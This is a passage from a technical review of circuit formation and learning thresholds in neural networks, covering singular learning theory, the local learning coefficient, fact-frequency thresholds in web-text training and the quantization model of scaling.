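- **Many tasks from a narrow cap:** it generalised inside the cap only.
- **Many tasks from a wide cap:** it generalised to all directions.

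The boundary of the last region is diagonal, so the necessary spread depends on the number of tasks. A threshold in *K* is therefore incomplete without a description of where the tasks lie.

### Weighing fit against complexity

Ridge regression has a higher loss on the training tasks than the pool predictor, so why would a network ever settle on it? Wurgaft and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of the pool predictor. If *s* is the memorising predictor's share in their mixture of the two, then:

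log(s/(1 − s)) = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔC

*N* is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and ΔC is how much more complex it is. Each predictor's complexity is estimated by writing it as a computer program, compressing the program and any data it needs with four different methods, and taking the size of the smallest file. The memorising program has to include the whole pool, so its file grows with *K*. The formula raises the file sizes to a power β. The values of α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to trained networks.

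The complexity term favours ridge regression while *N* is small, but with a small pool it is so slight that memorisation dominates almost from the start. The two predictors have equal shares when:

N = (ΔC/(γΔL))^(1/(1−α))

A larger pool delays this point by making memorising both more complex and less advantageous in loss. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling ΔC and halving ΔL would make the switch take 16 times as long.

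Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula separately for each combination of context length, number of dimensions and feedforward width. Each fit covered 11 training runs, with pools of 4 to 4,096 tasks, and held out 20 per cent of the combinations of pool size and training time for testing. For regression, the mixture explained an average of 97 per cent of the variation in the networks' predictions. The predicted share of memorisation correlated at 0.99 with a direct measure of how close the network was to each predictor. The fit is very good for a formula with three parameters, and removing any of them made it worse.

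However, the held-out points came from the same runs, so they mainly test whether the formula can fill gaps within a known range. Longer runs on a simpler task, estimating the mix of balls in an urn, were a harder test. Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks on 256 urns for 2 million steps and on 512 urns for 10 million. For the two largest pools, the networks moved towards memorisation more slowly than the formula predicted. With a constant learning rate, some levelled off before they had fully memorised the pool. The formula is therefore less reliable for large pools after very long training, which is the case on which Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues.

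Networks with wider feedforward blocks memorised more. The formula matched them only once β had been refitted for each width, so it describes the effect of model size without predicting it. The fitted β fell exponentially as width increased, which suggests that larger networks have a weaker preference for simple solutions. The size of the compressed file is only a rough guide to how hard a predictor is for a transformer to implement. In three classification settings, the researchers had to multiply the size of the generalising program by five to get a good fit. The local learning coefficient, which researchers estimate from a trained network's weights, could replace this measure.

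### Does this account compete with the race?

Wurgaft and colleagues present their account as an explanation of what drives the competition between circuits, but they do not propose a mechanism. In many experiments, their account makes the same predictions as a race between circuits, including that more diversity favours generalisation. The urn task supports their more general account, because its one-layer networks never form induction heads but still generalise first and memorise later, so this sequence cannot depend on induction heads.

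The accounts differ when an experiment changes how fast a circuit learns without changing the data or what the network can compute. In the Markov chain experiments, Gibson and colleagues cut the gradient to one part of the induction circuit, and the first threshold roughly doubled. This changed neither the loss nor the complexity of the two predictors, so the formula could match the result only with new fitted parameters. The race account predicts the direction of the shift and can also explain why identical runs reach different outcomes near the threshold.

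The race is therefore the better causal explanation of that threshold, while the formula better summarises how behaviour depends on pool size and training time away from the threshold. Neither Raventós and colleagues nor Wurgaft and colleagues slowed down one of the competing strategies in a regression network, so the regression threshold could still reflect a race, a preference for simpler solutions, or, in small networks, a limit on storage.

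## Reading circuit formation from the geometry of the loss

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, measures a solution's complexity from the network's weights, not from the size of a compressed program. Much of developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a network during training, builds on this theory.

For each solution a network might settle on, the theory compares the loss with how freely the weights can change before the loss rises. Measuring that freedom requires no knowledge of the circuit, so in principle it could reveal circuits that nobody has described. In one toy model, the theory accurately predicts a data threshold for an ideal Bayesian learner, but gradient descent does not follow that threshold.

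### Counting the constrained directions

A network can usually compute the same function with many different weights. For example, if a unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones unchanged, doubling the weights into it and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the function. "Singular" refers to models with this kind of redundancy.

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how much of this freedom exists near a particular solution. Take all the nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss. As ε shrinks, so does their volume, and λ is the exponent:

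volume ∝ ε^λ

In some cases the volume also includes a slowly changing factor, a power of log(1/ε).

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives an example with two weights. Let *u* and *v* be their differences from the trained values, and let the loss be (u + v)². Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss at zero, so the region with loss below ε is a strip along the line u + v = 0. The strip's width is proportional to √ε, so λ is one half, even though there are two weights.

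| Loss near the solution | Region with loss below ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | Disc with area proportional to ε | 1 |
| u² + v⁴ | Oval with area proportional to ε^(3/4) | 3/4 |
| (u + v)² | Strip with width proportional to √ε | 1/2 |
| u²v² | Cross along both axes, area proportional to √ε × log(1/ε) | 1/2 |

If the data determine all *d* weights, as in the first row, λ is d/2. In the last row, either of two components can do the same job alone. Changing either weight by itself has no effect, so testing the components one at a time would miss them.

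Researchers can't measure such a volume directly in a network with millions of weights, so they run a random search that starts from the trained weights and favours low loss, and record how far the loss rises on average. A larger average rise means fewer free directions.

Lakkapragada checked this method on small linear networks with a known λ (*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, 2025). The estimates followed the correct curve but were roughly 12 per cent too low. The true value is unknown for large transformers, so Urdshals, Lau and colleagues looked for independent evidence in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights (*Compressibility Measures Complexity*, 2025). They compressed saved checkpoints, for example by storing each weight at lower precision, until the loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher estimates tolerated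 less compression, and for lower precision the relationship was linear over much of training. The estimates therefore seem to reflect overall complexity at this scale, but a single number for a whole model cannot identify a circuit.

### The free-energy threshold

A Bayesian learner does not pick one set of weights. It gives every setting a probability proportional to a starting probability (the prior) times e^(−n × loss), where *n* is the number of training examples. A setting whose loss is much more than 1/n above a nearby solution's gets very little probability. The settings that matter are therefore those with ε near 1/n, and their volume is about n^(−λ). If the solution's own loss is *L*, the total probability around it is proportional to e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this total is the free energy:

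F ≈ nL + λ log n

The solution with the lowest free energy is the most probable. The loss term in the free energy grows in proportion to *n*, the number of training examples, while the complexity term grows only in proportion to log *n*, so more data favours accurate solutions over simple ones.

Suppose one solution has a lower loss than another by ΔL and a higher coefficient by Δλ. Their free energies are equal when nΔL = Δλ log n, or:

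n / log n = Δλ/ΔL

For a loss gain of 0.01 and an extra coefficient of 5, the right side is 500 and *n* is about 4,170. With 1,000 examples, the accurate solution's lower loss reduces its free energy by 10 units, but its complexity adds 35, so the simple solution dominates. With 10,000 examples, the reduction is 100 and the addition is 46, so the accurate solution dominates. The switch is fairly sharp, with odds of 10 to 1 for the simple solution at 3,900 examples and 10 to 1 against it at about 4,400.

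We can also read the formula as a threshold in data density. Suppose a circuit lowers the loss by 1 whenever a certain pattern occurs, and the pattern occurs in 1 per cent of examples. The average gain is then 0.01, and an ideal Bayesian learner favours the circuit after 4,170 examples, which contain about 42 occurrences. If the pattern occurs in only 0.1 per cent of examples, the learner needs about 54,500 examples, or 55 occurrences. The number of occurrences needed is therefore nearly constant, though slightly higher for rarer patterns. Model size does not appear in the formula, but it can change both ΔL and Δλ.

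Gradient descent does not necessarily switch solutions at this threshold. The Bayesian calculation compares all weight settings at once, whereas gradient descent moves from one setting to a neighbouring one. A better solution may lie beyond a region of high loss, or beyond a plateau that gradient descent does not cross before training ends. No established rule converts training steps into a value of *n*. The formula also does not explain why a threshold would move when one circuit learns more slowly, as it did in the Markov chain experiments.

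### Polygons in a toy model of superposition

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compares the two kinds of transition in a network small enough for exact calculation. A network is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. The toy model compresses six numbers into two and is trained to reconstruct all six. In each example, only one of the six is nonzero, with a random value between 0 and 1.

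The network assigns each feature an arrow in a plane. Features with arrows in similar directions interfere with each other, so good solutions spread the arrows out as regular polygons. Four, five or six arrows point to the corners of a square, pentagon or hexagon, and any remaining features are effectively left out. For a feature it leaves out, the network can always output zero, or it can output 1/12, the feature's average value. Chen and colleagues catalogued 18 families of solutions, including these three:

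| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, outputs zero for the sixth feature | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon, outputs the average for the sixth feature | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The hexagon fixes three numbers that the plain pentagon leaves free: two coordinates of the sixth arrow and one bias (a constant added to the output). Each adds one half to λ.

With these values, the two-term formula predicts a switch from the plain pentagon to the hexagon at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues added a constant for the prior, which penalises the hexagon's larger weights, and got 601. When they sampled weights from the Bayesian distribution at various dataset sizes, the switch came between 600 and 700. They had successfully calculated a data threshold from the properties of two solutions, but they needed to know both solutions exactly. They also needed the constant, which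 raised the estimate by about a third and is rarely available for larger networks.

Chen and colleagues then trained the network by gradient descent on 1,000 examples. Many runs started close to a square, and others from weights sampled at *n* = 100. The loss plateaued at the values for known polygons, with sudden drops between plateaus. They observed eight kinds of jump: five between variants of the square, and one each from a square variant to another square, from a square to a pentagon, and from the plain pentagon to the one that outputs the average. Every jump lowered the loss and raised the estimated coefficient. In one set of 30 runs, most made no jump.

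Chen and colleagues propose that every jump in training has a Bayesian counterpart, a switch between the same two solutions at some dataset size *n*. Their calculations support this for six of the eight kinds of jump. The other two are unclear because the switch would come at very small *n*, where the formula is unreliable.

Training does not always make the jumps that the Bayesian threshold predicts. No run jumped from the pentagon to the hexagon, although 1,000 examples is well above the threshold of 601. Networks trained on 1,000 examples did jump between the two pentagons, although the formula puts that switch at about 1,600. In this model, the coefficients help explain which way training moves, but the Bayesian threshold does not predict how much data a jump requires.

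### Stages in small transformers

Researchers usually don't know a transformer's competing solutions in advance, so they estimate λ at saved checkpoints and look for changes. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats flat points in the curve of λ as boundaries between stages. It applies this method to a two-layer language model with 3 million weights and a regression transformer with about 50,000. The regression transformer received a new task with every sequence, so it had no fixed pool of tasks to memorise.

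| Network | Steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0–900 | Predicts from pairs of adjacent tokens |
| Language model | 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| Language model | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads develop |
| Language model | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the context |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the context |
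| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |

Hoogland and colleagues also found no significant change in the final stage of each network, so most but not all boundaries in λ matched a change in structure or behaviour. Standard measures of curvature did not show clear boundaries in the regression network.

The induction circuit began to form before its attention patterns appeared. During the second stage, the heads that would later make up the circuit started writing to and reading from the same part of the network's residual stream. Hoogland and colleagues detected this with a separate measurement of those heads, and they could interpret the result because they knew what the finished circuit looked like.

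The coefficient λ fell while the previous-token heads were developing, and again during the two late regression stages. In the usual free-energy account, a network moves to more complex solutions as training proceeds. A fall in λ at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but no theory yet explains why λ falls at these points. In the regression network, many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero. The output then became insensitive to many other weights, which may account for part of the fall.

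These results show that λ and the circuits change together, but not that one causes the other. The method also dates stages only after the fact, because recognising a flat point in a curve requires later checkpoints.

### A general solution that gives way to memorisation

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses the free-energy formula to explain why some regression networks generalise first and memorise later. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million weights on pools of 1 to 32,768 tasks. With 16 to 128 tasks, the network first approached ridge regression and then moved to the pool predictor. With 362 or more, it stayed with ridge regression until training ended.

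Their explanation depends on how the two solutions compare as the pool grows:

- **Small pools:** memorising gives a lower loss and is also simpler, so the network memorises directly.
- **Intermediate pools:** memorising gives a lower loss but is more complex, so ridge regression comes first and memorisation replaces it.
- **Large pools:** memorising is much more complex and hardly lowers the loss, so the switch would need a very large *n*.

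The effects of loss and complexity compound. In the earlier example, halving the loss gain and doubling the extra coefficient raises the threshold from 4,170 to about 19,800.

Carroll and colleagues checked the explanation by estimating λ for the trained networks. For networks that memorised, λ rose with the size of the pool and passed the value for ridge regression at about the pool size where the temporary stage first appeared. These estimates are better evidence than a complexity measure taken from a computer program because they come from the networks themselves. However, they levelled off once the pool exceeded 32 tasks, which the explanation does not predict. The networks may have only approximated the pool predictor.

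Carroll and colleagues used the formula to predict the order of events, not the training step at which a network would switch. The formula also conflicts with their results for large pools. It implies that ridge regression should always give way eventually, because any fixed difference in loss comes to outweigh a difference in complexity, but their networks showed no sign of this above the diversity threshold. The cause could be limited capacity, too little training, a declining ability to learn, or a real difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent, and they did not determine which. The theory therefore explains the temporary stage better than the threshold above which ridge regression appears to persist.

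### A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

Studies of small networks don't show whether the geometry follows individual circuits in a full language model. Ji and colleagues tested this in November 2026 on Pythia-1B, using all 154 public checkpoints. The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one feedforward block, for a total of 144 components.

The task was to close nested brackets correctly. After "( [ ] (", for example, the next closing bracket must be ")". A simple algorithm solves the task by keeping a list of the brackets still open (a stack) and closing the most recent one first. Researchers therefore know the correct value of every intermediate quantity and can check whether the network represents and uses it.

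Ji and colleagues identified the circuit from interventions alone, without using the geometry. It has 26 components in five stages:

1. All nine components of the first layer encode the current bracket.
2. Five feedforward blocks and three heads update the record of open brackets.
3. Five heads in later layers read which type of bracket needs closing.
4. One feedforward block converts that type into a closing bracket.
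5. Three feedforward blocks near the output adjust the final prediction.

In a test of the second stage, removing the part of its output that carries the record of open brackets lowered accuracy on new strings from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent. Removing random parts of the same size left accuracy between 58.4 and 62.6 per cent.

The skill grew gradually and remained incomplete. With four types of bracket, the final model's accuracy was 59.5 per cent. In 77 per cent of its errors, it predicted an opening bracket where either an opening or a closing bracket was allowed. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the right one highest 86 per cent of the time. Because the growth was gradual, this case can test whether the geometry follows a growing circuit, but there was no sudden jump to predict.

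### What the geometry tracked

Ji and colleagues measured the causal effect and the Fisher trace of every component at every checkpoint. The causal effect is how much the model's predictions change when the component's output is set to zero. The Fisher trace, a geometric quantity, is how much the predictions change on average after small random changes to the component's weights.

In Pythia-1B, the usual random search moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the predictions, so it was no longer exploring the neighbourhood of the trained model. The researchers instead kept the changes small enough to preserve the predictions. Within that smaller range, the loss was almost exactly quadratic, so ordinary curvature accounted for nearly all of the learning-coefficient estimate.

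Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in a component's Fisher trace and changes in its causal effect had a median rank correlation of 0.51, after adjusting for overall loss, weight scale and training step. The correlation was positive for 97 per cent of components, but most of it reflected a trend across the whole model. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's causal effect with the median across all components, the correlation was still 0.50. The correlation was also only slightly higher inside the circuit (0.56) than outside it (0.49). The Fisher trace is therefore a weak guide to which component is changing.

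A count of strongly constrained directions is closer to the learning coefficient. Changes in this count correlated with changes in causal effect at 0.47 outside the circuit but at 0.09 inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component gains influence mainly along directions that the data already constrain, so its effect grows while the count stays almost the same.

For example, if a model has a single weight θ and its loss is s²(θ − 1)²/2, λ is one half for any nonzero s, but setting θ to zero raises the loss by s²/2. The coefficient can therefore stay the same while a circuit becomes much stronger, which is a serious limitation for studying self-reinforcing growth.

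The measure that most closely matched a component's causal effect was how sharply the predictions responded when its output was scaled slightly up or down. Changes in the two correlated at 0.97. Some agreement is expected, because causal effect was measured by setting the output to zero, which is an extreme case of scaling it down.

The Fisher traces also did not capture redundancy among the heads. Removing all eight first-layer heads together had a much larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. The sum of their Fisher traces correlated with the sum of the separate effects (0.71) but hardly at all with the joint effect (0.03).

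The results come from one model and one artificial task. At the final checkpoint, the ranking of components by estimated learning coefficient had a correlation of 0.64 with their ranking by causal effect. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues had not identified a circuit.

### Forecasts and records

Outside the toy model, these measures have so far recorded transitions but not predicted their thresholds. The correlations in Pythia-1B are not evidence of prediction, because they relate geometry to causal effect over the same intervals and do not show whether one changes first.

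Lakkapragada tested the hypothesis, borrowed from chemical reactions, that the time a transition takes depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. The relationship had the expected direction but explained little of the variation in timing. In the toy model of superposition, its direction depended on the method used to detect transitions, and Lakkapragada judged the result inconclusive.

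Even a close fit would not have provided a forecast, because calculating the change in free energy requires the network from after the transition. The speed of a chemical reaction also depends on the barrier between two states, and the difference in their free energy does not determine that barrier. Lakkapragada leaves estimating the barrier to future work.

Related research measures susceptibilities, which describe how a network's internal structure responds to a small change in the training data. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used them to find 510 interpretable groups of patterns in Pythia-14M, and the groups remained coherent when measured with models of up to 1.4 billion weights. It is still unknown whether the method works on the largest current models.

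Wang and Murfet ran the calculation in reverse, choosing a change in the data to produce a desired change in structure. They used this method to speed up, delay or prevent the formation of the induction circuit in their small language model. Their experiments are stronger evidence of causation than a correlation across checkpoints. But susceptibilities describe the response to very small changes in the data, so they indicate which patterns to add or remove but not the amount at which a circuit stops forming. Wang and Murfet set the new data mixture once, at the start of training, and left adjusting it during a run to future work.

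A measure designed for one known circuit has given earlier warning of its formation. Howe tracked induction heads in public Pythia checkpoints. After 1.07 billion tokens, the best previous-token score was already 0.37, about ten times its baseline, while the best induction score was only 0.019. At the next stage, the induction score was 0.93. Howe then fixed the detection rules before applying them to two generations of OLMo, a separate family of models, where the previous-token score again rose first. The method requires knowing that an induction head needs a previous-token head, and Howe tested it on checkpoints from runs that had already finished.

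## Facts diluted in web text and the effect of model size

The free-energy formula gave a data threshold for a toy model only because the model's competing solutions were known exactly. For language models, Gu and colleagues predict only how quickly a threshold falls as the model grows. Their prediction requires no knowledge of any circuit, just the rate at which loss on web text improves with model size. Their experiments, which dilute invented biographies in web text, are the clearest case of a density threshold that changes with model size.

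### Biographies in web text

Each invented person has a name and five attributes: birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. The values are random, so a model cannot work out one from another or from anything on the web. Each time a biography appears in training, its five sentences are in a new order, with wording chosen from several templates. To test a fact, the researchers give the model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and require an exact answer. Guessing scores about 0.4 per cent.

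The rest of the training text comes from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The table gives results for models with 70 million weights, trained on 32 billion tokens with 320,000 biographies. Each figure is an average over three random starts.

| Mixing ratio | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 0.30 | 7.3 |
| 0.35 | 27.5 |
| 0.40 | 40.4 |
| 0.45 | 58.1 |

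These models learned almost nothing up to a ratio of 0.25 and improved steadily above 0.3. The standard deviation across random starts was at most about 3 percentage points. In the item-label and Markov chain tasks, by contrast, some identical runs near the threshold succeeded and others failed, as one would expect from a race between circuits.

The 410-million-weight models trained on 1.28 million biographies, and their accuracy jumped from near zero at a mixing ratio of 0.3 to 80 per cent at 0.4. At any given ratio, each biography appeared a quarter as often as in the 70-million-weight runs. The thresholds for the two model sizes are therefore not directly comparable, and their similarity does not mean that size has no effect. When Gu and colleagues used the same 320,000 biographies for every model, the critical model size was smaller at higher mixing ratios.

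They also found thresholds in the mixing ratio for models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights. Those runs were short, at one or two billion tokens, and used only 10,000 or 20,000 biographies.

### More exposures do not make up for a low ratio

In the toy model of sparse attention, low data density only delays learning, so a long enough run always succeeds. To test whether this also holds for facts diluted in web text, Gu and colleagues extended the training of a 70-million-weight model at a ratio of 0.2 from 32 to 512 billion tokens. By the end, each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, but accuracy was still near zero.

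In another set of runs, they varied the ratio but kept the number of exposures constant:

| Mixing ratio | Training tokens | Exposures per biography | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64 billion | about 400 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 32 billion | about 400 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 16 billion | about 400 | 87 |

The outcome depends on both the number of exposures and the text the model trains on between them. Changing the batch size made little difference, so the relevant measure seems to be a biography's share of the tokens rather than how often it appears per training step.

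The number of training steps needed to reach a given accuracy shows how the threshold develops. As the ratio r fell from 0.8 to about 0.4, that number grew in proportion to 1/r, as it would if the model needed a fixed number of exposures. Below 0.4 it grew much faster. At 0.25, reaching 40 per cent accuracy took more than twice as long as predicted by an exponential curve fitted to the higher ratios. No experiment can show that a model would never learn, but when training time grows this fast, the model is in practice unlikely to learn.

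### Dividing a limited capacity

Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone filling a knapsack, who should first pack whatever has the most value per kilogram. The knapsack is the model's capacity *M*, the amount of information it can hold about the data. The value of each bit is how much it lowers the average loss. An ideal learner fills its capacity with the most valuable bits, whichever dataset they come from.

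The threshold follows in four steps:

1. A bit about a biography lowers the loss only when that fact comes up. If each fact makes up a share *p* of the biography data, the bit is worth *rp*. Every fact is equally common, so this value stays the same until the model has stored them all.
2. Web text contains some very common patterns and a great many rare ones. The learner takes the most valuable first, so each further bit is worth less. If the loss on web text is C + AM^(−α), the next bit is worth (1 − r)αAM^(−(α+1)).
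3. If that is still more than *rp* when web text fills the whole capacity, the learner stores no biographies. They become worth storing when rp > (1 − r)αAM^(−(α+1)).
4. The frequency of a fact in the whole mixture is *f* = *rp*. When *r* is small, 1 − r is close to 1, so the threshold frequency is:

f_threshold ∝ M^(−(α+1))

A larger model has already stored the more valuable parts of web text. The remaining parts are less valuable, so rarer facts can compete with them for the model's capacity.

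A model with 70 million weights has enough capacity to store all 320,000 biographies. The five values in one biography amount to about 46 bits, so the full set needs about 15 million bits. Gu and colleagues adopt an earlier estimate of two bits per weight, which gives the model a capacity of about 140 million bits. The model doesn't learn the biographies because using its capacity for the web text reduces the loss more, whereas a storage limit probably sets the second Markov chain threshold.

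Once the ratio passes the threshold, the ideal learner should need only a small further increase to store the whole set. With the capacity just given, a threshold at 0.27 would mean complete recall by about 0.30. The models with 70 million weights improved much more slowly and had reached only 58 per cent recall at 0.45. A likely reason is that they were not trained for long enough, since the training time needed was rising steeply in that range.

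Like the free-energy formula, the derivation compares finished solutions and assumes that training finds the best one. It includes no training steps, learning rates or circuits. The exponent comes entirely from a scaling law, an empirical formula for how loss falls as models grow. *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) classes capacity allocation as an equilibrium theory because it describes which state is preferred but not how fast training gets there, or whether it does.

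### Testing the exponent

To measure the exponent, Gu and colleagues needed facts that appeared at many different frequencies in one training run. They divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups, made some groups much more common than others, and mixed them all into web text at a ratio of 0.01. For each model, they went through the groups from most to least common until accuracy fell below 80 per cent, and took the frequency at that point as the threshold.

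The threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. A separate fit of the loss on FineWeb-Edu gave an α of about 0.283, which gives a predicted exponent of 1.283.

| Increase in model size | Fall in threshold, measured exponent | Fall in threshold, predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 14 times | 19 times |
| 100 times | about 200 times | about 370 times |

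If a model needs a fact to make up one part in a million of its training text, a model ten times larger should need only about one part in 14 million.

The measured and predicted exponents agree well, but this is a weaker test of the theory than it appears. A simpler rule, in which the threshold is inversely proportional to model size, would give an exponent of 1. The loss scaling law contributes only the amount above 1, and the measured amount is only about half the predicted one. The formula also predicts only the ratio between two models' thresholds, so researchers have to measure one threshold before they can calculate the other.

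### Recalling more by training on less

In theory, removing half the biographies while keeping the mixing ratio fixed can lift the remaining ones above the threshold, because each becomes twice as common. Gu and colleagues tried this with a model of 410 million weights at a mixing ratio of 0.2. They discarded some of the biographies at random but still tested the model on all 1.28 million people.

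| Biographies kept | Accuracy on the full set (%) | Accuracy divided by share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 800,000 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 720,000 | 39.8 | 71 |
| 640,000 | 37.5 | 75 |
| 320,000 | 23.5 | 94 |

Discarding 44 per cent of the biographies took the model from recalling almost nothing to recalling about 40 per cent of all the facts. With only 80,000 more biographies, recall collapsed, which fits the narrow range that the theory predicts.

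The results can also be used to check how the threshold depends on the number of biographies. According to the formula, r/(1 − r) at the threshold should be proportional to that number. If the threshold is 0.2 for a set of 720,000 to 800,000 biographies, it should be about 0.29 to 0.31 for the full 1.28 million. In the earlier runs it was between 0.3 and 0.4, which is barely consistent with the formula.

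Applying the same rule to a set of 320,000 gives a rough comparison between model sizes. The threshold would be between 0.09 and 0.10 for 410 million weights, compared with 0.25 to 0.3 for 70 million. That means r/(1 − r) falls by a factor of three to four, while the measured exponent implies a factor of nearly eight. The larger model had far fewer training tokens per weight, which may have kept its threshold high, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exponent.

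Gu and colleagues obtained similar gains with real Wikipedia biographies of about 275,000 people, using a partly trained model with 410 million weights. At a ratio of 0.1, keeping only half the biographies quadrupled the number of facts the model learned. They also added short entries containing just a name, birth date and occupation, while keeping the overall ratio the same. When these entries made each fact about three times as frequent, the model learned about 20 times as many facts. One would expect such a disproportionate gain near a threshold.

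These results show that a dataset can be useless to a small model at a given mixing ratio but valuable to a large one, so testing datasets on small models to save money can be misleading.

### Facts in public models

Developers of public models rarely report how often a given fact appears in the training data. Gu and colleagues therefore used PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about facts from Wikidata, with monthly views of the relevant Wikipedia pages as a proxy for frequency. For each model, they estimated the popularity below which accuracy dropped under 60 per cent. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, this threshold generally decreased with model size, following a power law whose exponent differed between families.

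A single power law also fitted 30 models from several families reasonably well and predicted results for the separate OLMo family well. But the relationship is loose. When Gu and colleagues used it to estimate the size of GPT-4, they got 514 billion weights, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) also estimates undisclosed model sizes from how well the models recall obscure facts.

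In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured how well models recall academic references. They asked models to list ten publications on each of 24 topics and scored the accuracy of the details. For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion weights, the score followed an S-shaped curve in a weighted sum of the logarithms of the number of weights and the number of publications on the topic. The curve explained 60 per cent of the variation overall, and between 74 and 94 per cent within a single model family.

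A smooth curve for a topic is compatible with a threshold for each fact, because a topic includes publications of very different prominence. Smith and colleagues start from such a threshold but explain it differently. They suppose that a model stores more facts than it has dimensions, so the facts interfere with each other, and that it can recall a fact only when its signal exceeds the interference. Larger models have less interference, so they can recall rarer facts. A threshold that falls with model size is therefore not by itself evidence for the knapsack account.

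How often a fact appears in the training data does not fully determine whether a model learns it. *LMEnt* (2025) tests a one-billion-parameter model on PopQA every 20,000 training steps. Between tests, the model learned some facts that had appeared in its training data ten times or fewer and forgot some that had appeared more than a thousand times. The threshold is better understood as the frequency at which recall becomes likely.

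### The quantization model

The link between loss and frequency was proposed before the biography experiments. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that what networks learn comes in units, called quanta, that a network either has or lacks. A quantum can be a fact, an algorithm or some other skill. In this model, networks learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and the frequencies follow a power law in which the *k*-th most useful quantum helps on a share of examples proportional to k^(−(α+1)).

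Suppose first that model size is the limit. If each quantum takes up the same number of weights, a network with *N* weights learns a number *n* proportional to *N*. The loss that remains comes from all the quanta it has not learned, and adding up their frequencies gives a total proportional to N^(−α). The rarest quantum it has learned has a frequency proportional to n^(−(α+1)), which means that:

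threshold frequency ∝ N^(−(α+1))

Gu and colleagues derived the same exponent, but the agreement is not independent confirmation, because the two arguments are nearly the same calculation in opposite directions. Michaud and colleagues assume a power law for frequencies and derive one for the loss, while Gu and colleagues assume a power law for the loss and derive the value of the next bit.

When the amount of data limits learning, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network needs a fixed number of examples, τ, to learn any quantum. In a training set of *D* examples, the rarest quantum it can learn therefore has a frequency of τ/*D*. If τ is 1,000, a quantum must appear in at least 1 in 1,000 examples when the set has a million examples, and in at least 1 in 10,000 when it has ten million. The required fraction falls as the dataset grows, but the required count does not depend on the size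 of the dataset or the model.

To test the model, Michaud and colleagues built a task called multitask sparse parity. Each input contains 100 random bits and a marker for one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask has its own set of three bits, and the network must answer whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. Knowing only one or two of the three bits doesn't help. The subtask frequencies follow a power law with an exponent of 1.4, so the tenth subtask comes up 25 times less often than the first, and the hundredth comes up 630 times less often.

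The experiment used small networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 units. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped abruptly, generally earlier for the more common subtasks. Each subtask also had an approximate threshold for network width and another for dataset size, below which the network failed and above which it succeeded. The average loss over all 500 subtasks still fell smoothly because the drops came at different points.

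Learning time scaled as subtask frequency to the power −0.81, not −1 as the theory predicted, so the hundredth subtask took about 185 times as long to learn as the first instead of 630. The loss exponent for network size also differed from the prediction, and Michaud and colleagues suggest that width affects both how much the network can hold and how well it trains.

Whether language models learn this way is much less certain. In the Pythia family, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues interpret gradual improvement as the effect of many quanta on one prediction. They acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and that some sudden drops might be noise, because they had only one run at each size.

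"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also reports an attempt to find quanta directly by grouping tokens that produced similar gradients in a small Pythia model. Some groups corresponded to recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, while the loss scaling law implied 1.08. The method's uncertainty is at least 0.2, so its result is compatible with 1.08 and with many other values.

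In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) extend the quantization model to mixtures of datasets. They assume that all the datasets share a core of basic skills and that the datasets' specialised skills compete for the model's remaining capacity. On 64 models with a billion weights each, trained on different mixtures of 17 datasets, their method predicted the losses on held-out mixtures with an average error of 2.06 per cent. The best purely empirical formula had an error of 2.21 per cent and used many more fitted constants.

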